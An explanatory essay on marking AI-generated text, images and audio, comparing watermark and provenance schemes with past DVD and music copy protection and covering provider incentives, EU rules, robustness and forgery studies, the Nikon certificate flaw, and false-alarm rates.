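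Watermarks for DVDs stalled too. By 1999 two groups of companies were promoting rival watermarks that recorders would check for before making a copy. IBM, NEC, Hitachi, Pioneer and Sony backed Galaxy, while Philips, Macrovision and Digimarc backed Millennium. The groups joined forces in 2001, but DVD players were never generally required to detect a video watermark. Rivalry was therefore only part of the problem. Millions of players without a detector were already in people's homes, and a machine that recorded only unencrypted video did not need a CSS licence.

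### The end of protected music downloads

After SDMI failed, companies built their own systems. Apple's iTunes Store opened in 2003 with copy protection called FairPlay, and the iPod was practically the only portable player that could play its songs. Microsoft licensed a different system to other shops and device makers, and Sony had a third. When RealNetworks found a way in 2004 to sell songs that would play on the iPod, Apple changed the iPod's software to block those songs. Microsoft's Zune player, launched in 2006, could not play songs from shops that used Microsoft's earlier system.

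Someone who had bought 200 songs from iTunes at 99 cents each would have had to spend about $200 replacing them to switch to another brand of player. This suited Apple but not the record companies, which had insisted on protection and now depended on one shop that charged the same price for every song. In February 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published an open letter in favour of dropping protection. He wrote that in 2006 record companies had sold fewer than two billion protected songs online and more than 20 billion unprotected ones on CD. By those figures, protection covered less than a tenth of the songs sold, and anyone could copy the rest.

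EMI began selling unprotected songs through iTunes in May 2007. Amazon opened a store for unprotected MP3 files that September, and by early 2008 all four major record companies were selling there. In January 2009 Apple announced that it would drop protection on all four companies' songs, and the companies got more flexible pricing in return. According to *Copyright and DRM*, power in the industry passed from firms like EMI and Universal to firms like Apple, Amazon and Spotify.

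Most publishers of mass-market PC software had given up technical protection years earlier, partly for similar reasons. According to the same chapter, some programs checked for plug-in devices that interfered with one another, and some protected programs could not be used on the same computer. Falling prices also made copying less tempting. In 1983 Borland sold a programming tool for $49.95, when a typical competitor cost about $500. The games market kept technical protection by moving to consoles, where a single company controls both the machine and the software it accepts, and so does not need its rivals' agreement.

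Incompatible AI marks create much less pressure for change than incompatible copy protection did. A song that would not play annoyed the customer who had paid for it, but an AI provider's customers do not notice if its marks are incompatible with another provider's. The inconvenience falls on teachers, journalists and others who want to check a text, and most of the providers' revenue does not depend on them.

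### Why a provider hesitates to mark alone

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year but was divided over whether to release them. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, releasing the watermark seemed responsible but could hurt the company's revenue. The Journal reported that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. The real loss would probably have been smaller, because people often threaten to leave a service and then stay. But the survey suggests that a watermark costs a provider most when its rivals do not have one.

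*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) gives other reasons for providers to do little. A company gets good publicity for announcing a mark even if the mark is weak. A strong mark requires careful management of keys and access, and an open detector helps attackers. Political support can also disappear. A 2023 US presidential order cited watermarking, and the next administration rescinded the order in 2025.

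Suppose two providers each earn a profit of 10 if neither marks its output. If only one marks, it loses some users to its rival and earns 7, while the rival earns 13. If both mark, users gain nothing by switching, and each provider earns 11 because the public trusts AI services a little more. The table shows one provider's profit in each case, using these invented figures.

| | Rival marks | Rival does not mark |
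|---|---|---|
| Provider marks | 11 | 7 |
| Provider does not mark | 13 | 10 |

The provider earns more without a mark, whether the rival marks (13 against 11) or doesn't (10 against 7). The rival faces the same choice, so neither marks and each earns 10, although each would earn 11 if both marked.

### What a legal duty changes

A marking mandate adds a penalty for not marking. Let P be the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Under the mandate, a provider that does not mark earns 13 − P if its rival marks and 10 − P if its rival does not.

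If P is more than 3, a provider earns more by marking, whatever its rival does. If P is less than 2, it always earns more by not marking. Between 2 and 3, the better choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. When P is 2.5, for example, a provider whose rival marks earns 11 by marking and 10.5 by not marking. If the rival does not mark, the provider earns 7 by marking and 7.5 by not marking. The result could therefore be that both providers mark or that neither does.

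In that middle range, a public commitment can lead companies to mark their content. A company that can see its main competitors have signed the EU's Code of Practice has less reason to fear being the only one that marks. Signing also saves work because, according to the European Commission, different national authorities will individually assess the measures of companies that haven't signed.

The example assumes users can switch only to the other provider. If both mark and some users leave for an unmarked open-weight model, each provider might earn 9 instead of 11. P would then have to exceed 4 to keep a provider from dropping its mark while its rival kept marking. Both would also be better off if nobody had to mark, so they would share a reason to lobby against the duty.

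An authority can fairly easily check whether a large provider marks its output at all, so a provider that uses no mark may well be fined. It is much harder to judge whether a mark is strong enough. If a stronger mark is expensive or drives users away, two providers that both obey the law may still face the original dilemma over how strong to make their marks.

### Shared marks for pictures, separate ones for text

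The Code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 signed the section on providers, which is also open to companies that sell marking or detection tools. Amazon was not on the list. The Commission planned two task forces where signatories would share practices and work on improving the techniques.

Companies have come closest to a common scheme for images. OpenAI uses both the shared C2PA metadata format and the SynthID watermark from Google, one of its main competitors. It began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT and its API in May 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). OpenAI now adds SynthID to its generated audio too.

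Companies that use the same watermark still have no single place to check for it. OpenAI's public tool is designed to find SynthID watermarks only in OpenAI's output. Google's Gemini has detected SynthID in pictures from several providers, so a common checker is possible when companies share a technology.

For text, even the methods differ. Anthropic uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text with its own key, while OpenAI developed a separate method, textGrain. At each step of generating text, textGrain prepares several versions of the model's probabilities that average out to the original ones. It uses a secret key to select one version, then makes a fresh random choice from it.

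Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 70% and "overcast" 30%. One version of these probabilities might give "grey" 90%, and the other 50%. If the key selects each version equally often, "grey" still appears 70% of the time overall. A detector can use the key to identify where each version applied and check whether "grey" appeared more often where its probability was raised.

OpenAI says it wanted more control over the tradeoff between how easily it can detect the mark and how much answers to the same prompt vary. It plans to open-source textGrain, which would let other companies adopt the method. But those companies would presumably keep their own keys, as Anthropic does, so a reader would still need access to each company's detector.

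A study for the European Commission (May 2026) sets a higher standard, defining interoperability as the feasibility of a single way to detect marks, regardless of provider or technology. The Code offers a shared way of sending queries as one route to interoperable detectors by February 2027. This would bring signatories closer to the study's standard, but they would also have to coordinate error rates, because each extra detector, like each of a provider's old keys, adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten detectors that each independently flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake would together flag almost 10%.

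Different access rules are another obstacle. Research, academic and similar institutions can apply to use OpenAI's text detector if they study subjects such as text provenance and the reliability of detection, but the programme doesn't currently allow other uses. A newsroom that only wants to check a suspicious article may therefore have to wait for access, even if a common query format exists by then.

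### Marking by region, and the backlash

Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark by region, though it is still considering other approaches. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only for users in the EU. Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its developer interface can switch marking on anywhere, but it is off by default. A company that builds a chatbot for European customers on that interface therefore has to switch marking on or mark the text in some other way.

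According to Rijo, OpenAI told users that it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" and that a regional start would leave room to learn. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI's caution may well be sincere, but it is also what the payoff example predicts. OpenAI adds a mark where the law requires one and elsewhere mostly leaves the choice to business customers. An American subscriber can therefore avoid the watermark by moving from Claude to ChatGPT, while a French subscriber who moves still gets marked text.

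Some Claude subscribers cancelled over the watermark in August 2026, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Stanciuc. They were reacting to the announcement, because Anthropic did not release its first models with marked text until September. The report gives no number, so the cancellations show that some users object, but not that a provider would lose much business by marking text. The developer of the most popular removal tool supported attribution in principle but complained that the mark treats authorship as "a binary thing", without distinguishing text Claude wrote from text it only helped to edit.

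Other critics feared that marking text would make the writing worse. OpenAI found no such effect in its tests. Differences on its benchmarks were within normal variation, and users did not give more thumbs-down ratings. But some users object to the possibility of detection, not the quality of the text, so better technology may do little to reduce the commercial risk. Businesses that publish AI content may have a similar worry. Uuk cites a comment by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated.

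### No equivalent of the player licence

Manufacturers needed the CSS licence to have a product to sell, but an AI provider can refuse to join a marking scheme and still sell its service, and customers can use the output in any program.

Content Credentials include something a little like a licence, because the organisations that maintain the list of trusted certificate issuers can set conditions. But a picture without a trusted signature still opens normally. These conditions would matter more if news agencies, insurers or courts began to reject pictures without a trusted record. Makers of cameras and editing software would then need certificates to satisfy their customers. A provider whose users want to pass off AI pictures as photographs would still have little reason to apply for one.

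Access to the European market is a stronger incentive. A provider that wants to sell there has to accept the marking duty, much as a DVD manufacturer had to accept region codes. But the CSS licence came with one encryption system that every player used, while Article 50 lets each provider choose its own technique. The law can therefore get almost every large company to mark its output without getting them to use the same mark.

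### No shared test of robustness

Companies that choose different marks could still agree on how well a mark must work. Nemecek and colleagues accept that a law can leave the performance figures to others, as the US Clean Air Act does by directing the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollution limits. But nobody has yet set such figures for AI marks, and the Code's signatories still use their own tests rather than a common one.

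To illustrate the problem, the researchers made five samples with each of four marking systems and altered them in ways users commonly do. Google's text watermark and Meta's audio watermark were detectable in nine of the ten original samples but in only one of 20 altered ones. Meta's image and video watermarks were detectable in all ten originals and in 19 of 20 altered samples. The original texts scored at most 0.007 above the detection threshold, so even a slight loss would have pushed them below it. The researchers also used open versions of the systems instead of the companies' live services. The test shows why a common standard would be useful, but it is too small to rank the systems.

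OpenAI's published detection rates for its watermark vary widely with the test. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, as Rijo reports. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, and fell to 17% after 25% of the words had changed. In a separate test across the EU's 24 official languages, before OpenAI strengthened the watermark for weaker languages, detection ranged from 42.2% of marked texts in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. Because a company could truthfully advertise 95% or 42% for the same method, buyers and regulators can't compare OpenAI's watermark fairly with Claude's unless both companies test the same lengths, subjects, languages and edits.

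### Standards, audits and penalties

Nemecek and colleagues propose three layers of rules to replace the companies' own assurances. The technical layer would be a shared library of tests for every type of content. Providers would submit their marking systems for testing, and a public registry would list how well the marks survived edits such as paraphrasing, image compression and added noise. The US standards agency NIST would run the registry and certify results, while a consortium, which could move faster than NIST, would develop the tests.

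A draft scorecard suggests the standard they want. For the top mark in one category, a detector must find at least 95% of marked content when it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked content, and at least 90% when it wrongly flags only 0.1%. On OpenAI's psychology texts, textGrain roughly meets the first condition on 400-token passages but misses it on 200-token ones. If a standard did not fix the length of the test passages, providers could choose a length that improves their results.

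The second layer is independent auditing. Accredited laboratories would test detectors before release, at regular intervals afterwards and after any serious failure. An auditor would send content to the detector and see the results without seeing the key. To prevent leaks, the detector would stay on the provider's premises, and the auditor could make only a limited number of queries. Providers could also publish a hash of their settings, so an auditor could later confirm that the system in use was the one that passed.

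Auditors would need more than a fixed test, because companies can design a product to pass it. Nemecek and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed the standard laboratory test for years until independent road tests exposed them. A watermark tuned to survive one paraphrasing program might likewise fail against another.

The third layer is penalties and conditions of sale. Every provider would have to take the shared tests and publish the results, but only systems for sensitive uses such as elections and education would need an accredited audit. The organisation using a system for these purposes would pay for the audit, not the developer who released the model's weights. Authorities could fine companies that failed or refused, list them publicly, or bar them from regulated sectors. Countries could recognise one another's certificates, as many already do for the security of IT products.

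Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that all this would burden small companies and open-source projects, and that no standard can guarantee that a mark will withstand an attacker with unlimited resources. Reliable marks could also help someone trace individual users, so the researchers would certify only marks that identify a provider or a model. Another objection is that labelling some misleading content makes people more inclined to believe the rest. The researchers reply that this false confidence comes from weak, unaudited marks, which standards would address. That is only partly convincing, since some generators will not use the marks, however well tested they are.

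The certification of encryption products is a precedent for getting companies to take part voluntarily. Private laboratories test the products, NIST validates the results, and US government agencies buy only products that pass. Manufacturers who want government business therefore have a reason to meet the standard, even though NIST cannot regulate them. Governments, universities and large companies could similarly refuse to buy AI services whose marks have not passed an independent test. This would give them some of the leverage that film studios had over DVD manufacturers, but only over providers that want their business.

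## Forged marks and false alarms

Robustness tests measure how often a mark disappears. But someone can also forge a mark, or a detector can raise a false alarm by flagging unmarked content. Fábrega and colleagues therefore looked for unforgeability and soundness (avoiding false alarms), as well as robustness, when they analysed policy documents on AI marks.

Forgery was hardly a problem for copy protection. Pirates wanted films without protection, and nobody gained by adding a "do not copy" flag to a home video. But an AI mark indicates where content came from, so a false one can be useful. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes "reversal" attacks, which make real content look AI-generated or AI-generated content look real. An official caught on video taking a bribe could have an AI mark added to the recording and then dismiss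 it as fake. Someone who wants people to believe a fake photograph would instead attach a signed record that it came from a camera.

Crude tools for the first kind of attack already exist. According to Roboin Blog (2025), programs that add the visible logo of OpenAI's Sora 2 to ordinary videos appeared in October 2025.

### Forging text watermarks

A forger who collects enough marked text can imitate the pattern without the secret key. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 30,000 queries to a marked model were enough to forge its watermark in around 80% of attempts. The queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices at the time. A variant that added the mark to existing text succeeded at least 74% of the time against a detector set to flag one in 1,000 unmarked texts.

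The attack worked just as well for harmful texts. In one example, the marked model refused every harmful request, but the forger's own model refused only 4% of them. The provider could then get the blame for text its own model would never have written.

Newer attacks need far less material. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports a 62% success rate against one watermark after training a small model on only 100 pairs of texts. An earlier method succeeded 6% of the time with 10,000 examples. Both studies attacked research watermarks, so their success rates may not apply to Claude or Gemini. The providers also restrict access to their detectors, so forgers cannot easily check whether a forgery has worked.

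The simplest way to forge a mark is to change a few words in a text that already carries one, which requires no imitation of the mark. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which edits turn a marked piece of praise into a harsh critique. Replacing five tokens is enough to reverse a review's verdict or put a "not" into several sentences, but in the earlier 200-token example it spoils at most 25 scores, which lowers z only from 4.2 to 3.7.

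Robustness makes forgery easier. *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024) explains that a forger need not get every word right, because the detector only checks whether the total score passes a threshold. Designers can make the pattern harder to learn by having each choice depend on more of the preceding words, but *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) notes that this makes the mark less robust. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens, 81% of the scores survive when each depends on one preceding token, but only 59% when each depends on four. A standard that rewarded robustness alone would therefore push providers towards marks that are easier to forge.

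*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* found that forgeries made by imitation contain traces that a provider can test for. Such a test is less likely to detect a few altered words in a text whose mark is genuine.

### Forging image watermarks

The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) reports that a forger needs only one marked picture to forge some image watermarks. The forger can transfer its mark to an existing photograph or generate a new picture that inherits it. *Reject and Report* (2026) tested both kinds of forgery against the research watermark PRC on two versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator. The table shows how often the detector accepted the forgery as genuine, and each range covers the two versions.

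| Defence | New picture that inherits the mark | Mark transferred to an existing picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75–96% | 99% |
| SemBind | 3–17% | 1–17% |
| G-Cos | 13–73% | 37–97% |
| PGID-F | 52–55% | 78–81% |
| L-SPD | 82–83% | 100% |

SemBind did best and still accepted every genuinely marked picture. But a forger who gets one attempt in six past it can keep trying, unless the provider limits access to the detector.

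Providers can also defend against forgery by switching at random between several secret keys. A forger who learns from many marked pictures then blends the keys' patterns, and the detector rejects any picture that matches more than one key. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) reports that, in a preliminary test on the Tree-Ring watermark, successful forgeries fell from 100% with one key to 2% with four. When the forger had only five marked pictures to learn from, 45% of forgeries still succeeded, though they looked poor.

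Evidence on deployed image watermarks is limited. In 2026 a developer claimed to be able to insert Google's SynthID mark into other pictures, but Google denied it (Weatherbed, *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*).

### The Nikon certificates

Signed metadata should be harder to forge, but the camera holds the signing key, and a fault can make it sign the wrong picture. In August 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work people need to trust. About a week later the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could make it sign a picture taken on a camera without the feature. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service.

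Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He bypassed the cryptography without breaking it, as heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out.

Later that month Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service, and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This did not immediately stop the forgeries. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. The usual checking tools also continued to accept Horshack's pictures unless someone switched on the check for revoked certificates, which was off by default.

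In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they tested a signed AI image from the camera. Adobe's checker showed the signature as valid, another certified checker showed it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

### What revocation does to honest files

Nikon's decision also voided the credentials of genuine pictures by honest photographers, such as a photo of a protest taken with the service in its first week. By contrast, when the AACS authority revoked a player's keys, discs already sold still played.

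C2PA's specification uses dates to try to protect honest files when a signing certificate is revoked. A file can carry a trusted time-stamp, in which an independent service certifies that the signature existed at a given time. If that time is before the revocation, the file stays valid. A file without a trusted time-stamp fails validation once the checker detects the revocation. Files signed by an offline camera may lack a time-stamp, though C2PA's implementation guidance describes how to add one later.

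This rule works well when a thief steals a key on a known date, but Nikon's camera had the fault from the day the service began. If the revocation had applied only from the day Nikon acted, forgeries with earlier time-stamps would have stayed valid. If it had applied from the launch, every genuine picture would have failed too. The signatures could not be used to tell forgeries from genuine pictures, because the same cameras had signed both. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that they could replace a file's time-stamp without the checkers detecting the change, so dates are a weak basis for deciding which signatures stay valid.

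The specification makes the online check for revoked certificates optional because a query can reveal which file someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues want to make the check compulsory and let checkers use lists of revoked certificates, which they say would protect privacy better.

Genuine files can also fail the check without a revocation. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Under the specification, a file without a valid time-stamp passes only while the signer's certificate is current. American officials have to keep election records for 22 months, so a file could stop passing before that period ends.

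Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. Version 2.3 of the specification included some of their suggestions in January 2026, but they say the next version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### How many positive results are right

Watermark detectors also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that whoever sets the detection threshold chooses how often unmarked text is flagged by chance.

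Suppose a detector checks a million texts, of which 10,000 (1%) are marked, and correctly flags 8,000 (80%) of the marked ones. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags one of the 990,000 unmarked texts.

| False-alarm rate | Marked texts flagged | Unmarked texts flagged | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | 99 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |
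| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |

In general, if p is the share of texts that are marked, s the share of marked texts the detector finds, and f the false-alarm rate, then

Share of positives that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100, an editor who dropped writers because of a positive result would be wrong more often than right if marked texts were very rare. If 30% of the texts were marked, 97% of positives would be right at the same rate. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence in a class where many students use a chatbot that marks its output than in one where hardly anyone does.

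OpenAI's published detection rate of about 80% for 200-token psychology passages came from a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, the same rate as in the bottom row. A stricter threshold misses more marked text. In the earlier example with an average score of 0.65, reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 lowers detection from 98% to 71% for 200 tokens, and from about half to 7% for 60 tokens.

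Universities have good reason to accept that loss. If students hand in 50,000 essays a year written without AI, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 produces 500 false accusations, while 1 in 10,000 produces five. A student who submits 40 honest essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm at the higher rate and 0.4% at the lower one. Testing the same essay again with the same key gives the same score, but testing another essay by the same student provides new evidence.

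These false alarms should at least be no more common for non-native speakers, because the score of a human-written text is like the result of a series of coin tosses, whoever wrote it. Style-based tools may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than other writers.

### When a correct positive misleads

A detector can find a real mark and still mislead people, because it cannot distinguish text an AI wrote from text an AI translated or heavily edited. Axios gives the example of press officers who draft a release themselves and then have Claude translate it.

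Marks on human drafts that AI has translated or heavily edited can matter more than false alarms. Suppose such texts make up a quarter of the marked texts in the example above. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, 99% of the texts the detector flags carry the mark, but a chatbot wrote only 74% of the flagged texts from scratch. A lower false-alarm rate would hardly change that figure. Students writing in a second language probably use AI for translation and editing more than their classmates do, so they may still face more accusations.

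Photographs raise the same problem. Since February 2025 Google has added its SynthID watermark to real photos that people edit with a generative tool in Google Photos, according to Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025). Some edits are too small to mark, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background. Larger edits get a mark, even if most of the picture is still what the camera recorded.

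An attacker can help discredit a real event without forging anything. In one of Young and colleagues' scenarios, someone makes an insignificant AI edit to a genuine photograph, and the editing tool truthfully marks the result. If a checker reports only "AI-generated or modified", viewers may conclude that the photograph is fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit was made and, if possible, a small copy of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

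### Signed watermarks and combined marks

A signed watermark contains a digital signature as its payload. Anyone with the public key could check it, but only the provider could create a new one. The signature is hard to fit in because a common type is 512 bits long, eight times the payload in the earlier image example. A single wrong bit makes it invalid, so the mark also needs extra bits to correct errors. In a 200-token answer, each token would have to carry more than 2.5 bits on average, which is probably more than the choice of words allows in most texts.

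A signature also does not stop someone from copying the whole mark to another picture, where the signature remains valid. The provider can tie the signature to the picture's content, but then cropping or compressing the original picture may invalidate it.

Young and colleagues prefer to combine a watermark with signed metadata. The metadata contains a hash of the original file, and the watermark contains a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the metadata. If a platform strips the metadata from the file, the checker can use the watermark to recover the stored copy. If someone copies the watermark onto a different picture, the hash does not match and the checker withholds a confident result.

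They examined 60 combinations of results from metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all of these needed a signed record whose hash matched the file. They advise developers of public checking tools to consider showing only such results and leaving weaker signals to forensic experts. This would prevent many false accusations, but compressing or cropping an image breaks the hash match, so the public would often see no result for images that AI did generate.

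The two marks can also contradict each other. An AI-generated picture might keep its watermark while carrying a validly signed record that lists a camera as its source. A tool that checks only the signature would miss the conflict. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) stresses that a valid signature does not make the record true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats such a disagreement as a concrete reason to investigate.

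Combining marks works best when an online service does the signing. Young and colleagues do not expect ordinary offline cameras to provide high confidence, and recommend sealed hardware that protects the key and the signing process. They still expect state-backed attackers to defeat metadata, watermarks and fingerprints.

A student or writer whose plain text tests positive has no second mark to cite in their defence. Drafts, notes and a document's editing history are better evidence of who wrote the text, and a university can ask for them before it accuses anyone.

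## What marking achieves with ordinary users

Most people who bought protected music and films never tried to defeat the protection. It could still stop them from making a copy for a friend or interfere with playing what they had paid for.

### Casual copying and the paying customer

Casual copying was common long before music had any technical protection. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, published a survey showing that about four in ten Americans over the age of ten had taped recorded music in the previous year. Protection should work best against people like these, because they will not look for a cracking program.

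The four major record companies dropped copy protection from music downloads at different times between 2007 and 2009. Laurina Zhang's *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2014) used this staggered timing to compare albums that had lost protection with albums that still had it. The data cover monthly album sales in shops and online from 1992 to mid-2012 (Copyright Evidence, *Zhang (2012)*). Removing protection raised digital sales by 10%, and the paper's later journal version gives the same figure. Sales should have fallen if protection had been preventing many casual copies that would have replaced purchases.

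The gain was uneven. In a September 2014 draft, Zhang reported that sales of lower-selling albums rose by 30%, while top sellers did not benefit. This may be because people discover obscure albums through friends' copies but already know the hits.

This result is consistent with the estimate that a crack soon after release costs a PC game about a fifth of its revenue. The games had no unprotected edition, but record companies were already selling the same albums on unprotected CDs, so unprotected downloads gave pirates little they didn't already have.

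Copy protection can also push paying customers towards piracy. *Removal of restrictions can decrease music piracy* (2011) describes a mathematical model by Dinah Vernik of Rice University and two colleagues at Duke, in which restrictions make piracy harder but also burden legal buyers. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a song is worth $1.50 to a listener, costs 99 cents in a shop, and takes $1.10 worth of effort and risk to get illegally. The listener gains 51 cents by buying it and 40 cents by pirating it, so he buys. If the shop then adds protection that makes the bought copy worth 30 cents less to him and adds 10 cents' worth of effort and risk to piracy, he gains 21 cents by buying and 30 cents by pirating, so he pirates the song instead.

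In 2005, copy protection made some paying customers' computers less secure. Sony BMG sold CDs that played normally in a CD player but installed copy-limiting software on Windows PCs. One version hid itself in the operating system, as malware does. The security researcher Mark Russinovich found it on his own computer and published his analysis on 31 October. Within two weeks, other malware was using Sony BMG's software to hide. Edward Felten, who had led the attack on the SDMI watermarks, and a Princeton colleague then showed that Sony BMG's uninstaller opened another security hole. The company had sold about two million of the discs before it recalled them, and it settled several lawsuits. Anyone who had illegally downloaded the same albums as MP3 files had avoided the software.

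Convenient legal services probably did more than copy protection to reduce casual copying. When the television network NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes in December 2007, piracy of them rose by about 11%, according to a study led by the economist Brett Danaher. Music sales did not suffer when shops removed the protection but kept selling the music. It is hard to tell exactly how much convenience and protection each contributed, because services such as Spotify and Netflix are convenient but also encrypt what they deliver, though subscribers rarely notice the encryption.

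An invisible AI mark is just as easy to ignore, but it can still fail ordinary users if the generator never adds it or everyday handling destroys it.

### How many generators mark their output

For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators before the European duty applied. They asked each one for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and any watermark their software could detect, and read the providers' documentation. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems (38%), five of which marked only some of their images.

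| Type of system | Tested | Marked at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that run their own model | 10 | 8 |
| Apps that name the outside model they use | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps hosted on the Hugging Face platform | 10 | 2 |
| Apps that do not name their model | 15 | 3 |

Big companies did much better at marking than small apps, so the share of AI pictures with a mark was probably higher than 38%. But twelve systems used metadata, which is easy to remove, and only eight used a watermark (one used both). The count may leave out watermarks that providers kept secret.

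When one company built on another's models, the marking often did not carry over. Stability AI marked the output of its own service, for example, but many apps built on its models produced pictures with no detectable mark. The AI Act now makes the provider of each app responsible for marking its output. Enforcing that may be difficult, because only three of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face came from a company based in an EU country.

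Visible labels were even rarer. Nine systems put one in the picture, and five of those let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. Rijsbosch and colleagues suspect that providers avoid these labels because of their effect on the user's experience, not because of cost or technical difficulty.

### What everyday edits do to a mark

In the small robustness test by Nemecek and colleagues, marks in images and video survived editing far better than marks in text and audio. The table gives the results for each medium, based on two edited versions of each of five samples. The AI model GPT-4o did the paraphrasing and summarising.

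| Medium | Watermark | Edits | Originals detected | Edited versions detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SynthID-Text | Paraphrase, summary | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Audio | AudioSeal | Changed speed, added noise | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Images | PixelSeal | JPEG compression, added noise | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Video | VideoSeal | Changed speed, added noise | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

Even if marks survived editing 26% of the time, a test of ten edited texts would find no surviving marks about one time in 20. The text edits were also much heavier than the others, because a paraphrase or summary replaces most of the words, while compression barely changes how a picture looks.

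A larger benchmark confirms the good result for images. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested 12 openly available methods on 85 images, 46 audio clips and six short videos. Every image watermark that passed their basic test, which required surviving ordinary JPEG compression, also survived resizing, slight blurring and changes of brightness.

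Cropping was the main weakness. When the researchers cropped images to the central quarter of their area, several methods did no better than guessing. PixelSeal still read 83% of its payload bits correctly, more than the 65% it needs for a reliable match. Cutting one face out of a group photograph may therefore destroy one company's mark but not another's.

A surviving mark may also be too damaged to identify the file. After JPEG compression, the payload recovered from a light version of PixelSeal was close enough to match the expected one in every image, but all 256 bits were right in only 32% of them. An approximate match is enough to confirm a suspected source, but not to look up an unknown serial number unless the payload includes extra bits to correct errors, as it does in another method, TrustMark. At its normal strength, TrustMark recovered its exact payload from every compressed image.

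Kazempourradi and colleagues got much better results with the audio watermark AudioSeal than Nemecek's group did. Its exact payload survived in 98% of cases on average across ten changes, including MP3 compression and mild noise. However, they did not test changes in playback speed, which had destroyed the mark in all five of the other group's samples. Nemecek's group may also have used stronger noise. A podcast that someone compresses and uploads should therefore keep its mark, but a clip that someone speeds up for a short video may lose it.

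Marked text can be hard to detect even when nobody has edited it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it found 39% of the marked answers at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. OpenAI reported about 80% for its own method on 200-token psychology texts. The SynthID-Text test used a plain average of the scores, and a trained detector might have come closer to OpenAI's figure.

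The detector could barely tell watermarked programs from unmarked ones. It ranked a marked program above an unmarked one only 55% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. More than a quarter of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark. Most were also short, and on one of the models fewer than one in a hundred reached 200 tokens.

### How labels change belief

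A machine-readable mark has no effect on readers until someone turns it into a label they can see. In experiments, labels make people more sceptical. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images. Across two experiments, labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A reduction of 0.25 moves a person of average belief down to about the 40th percentile. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27.

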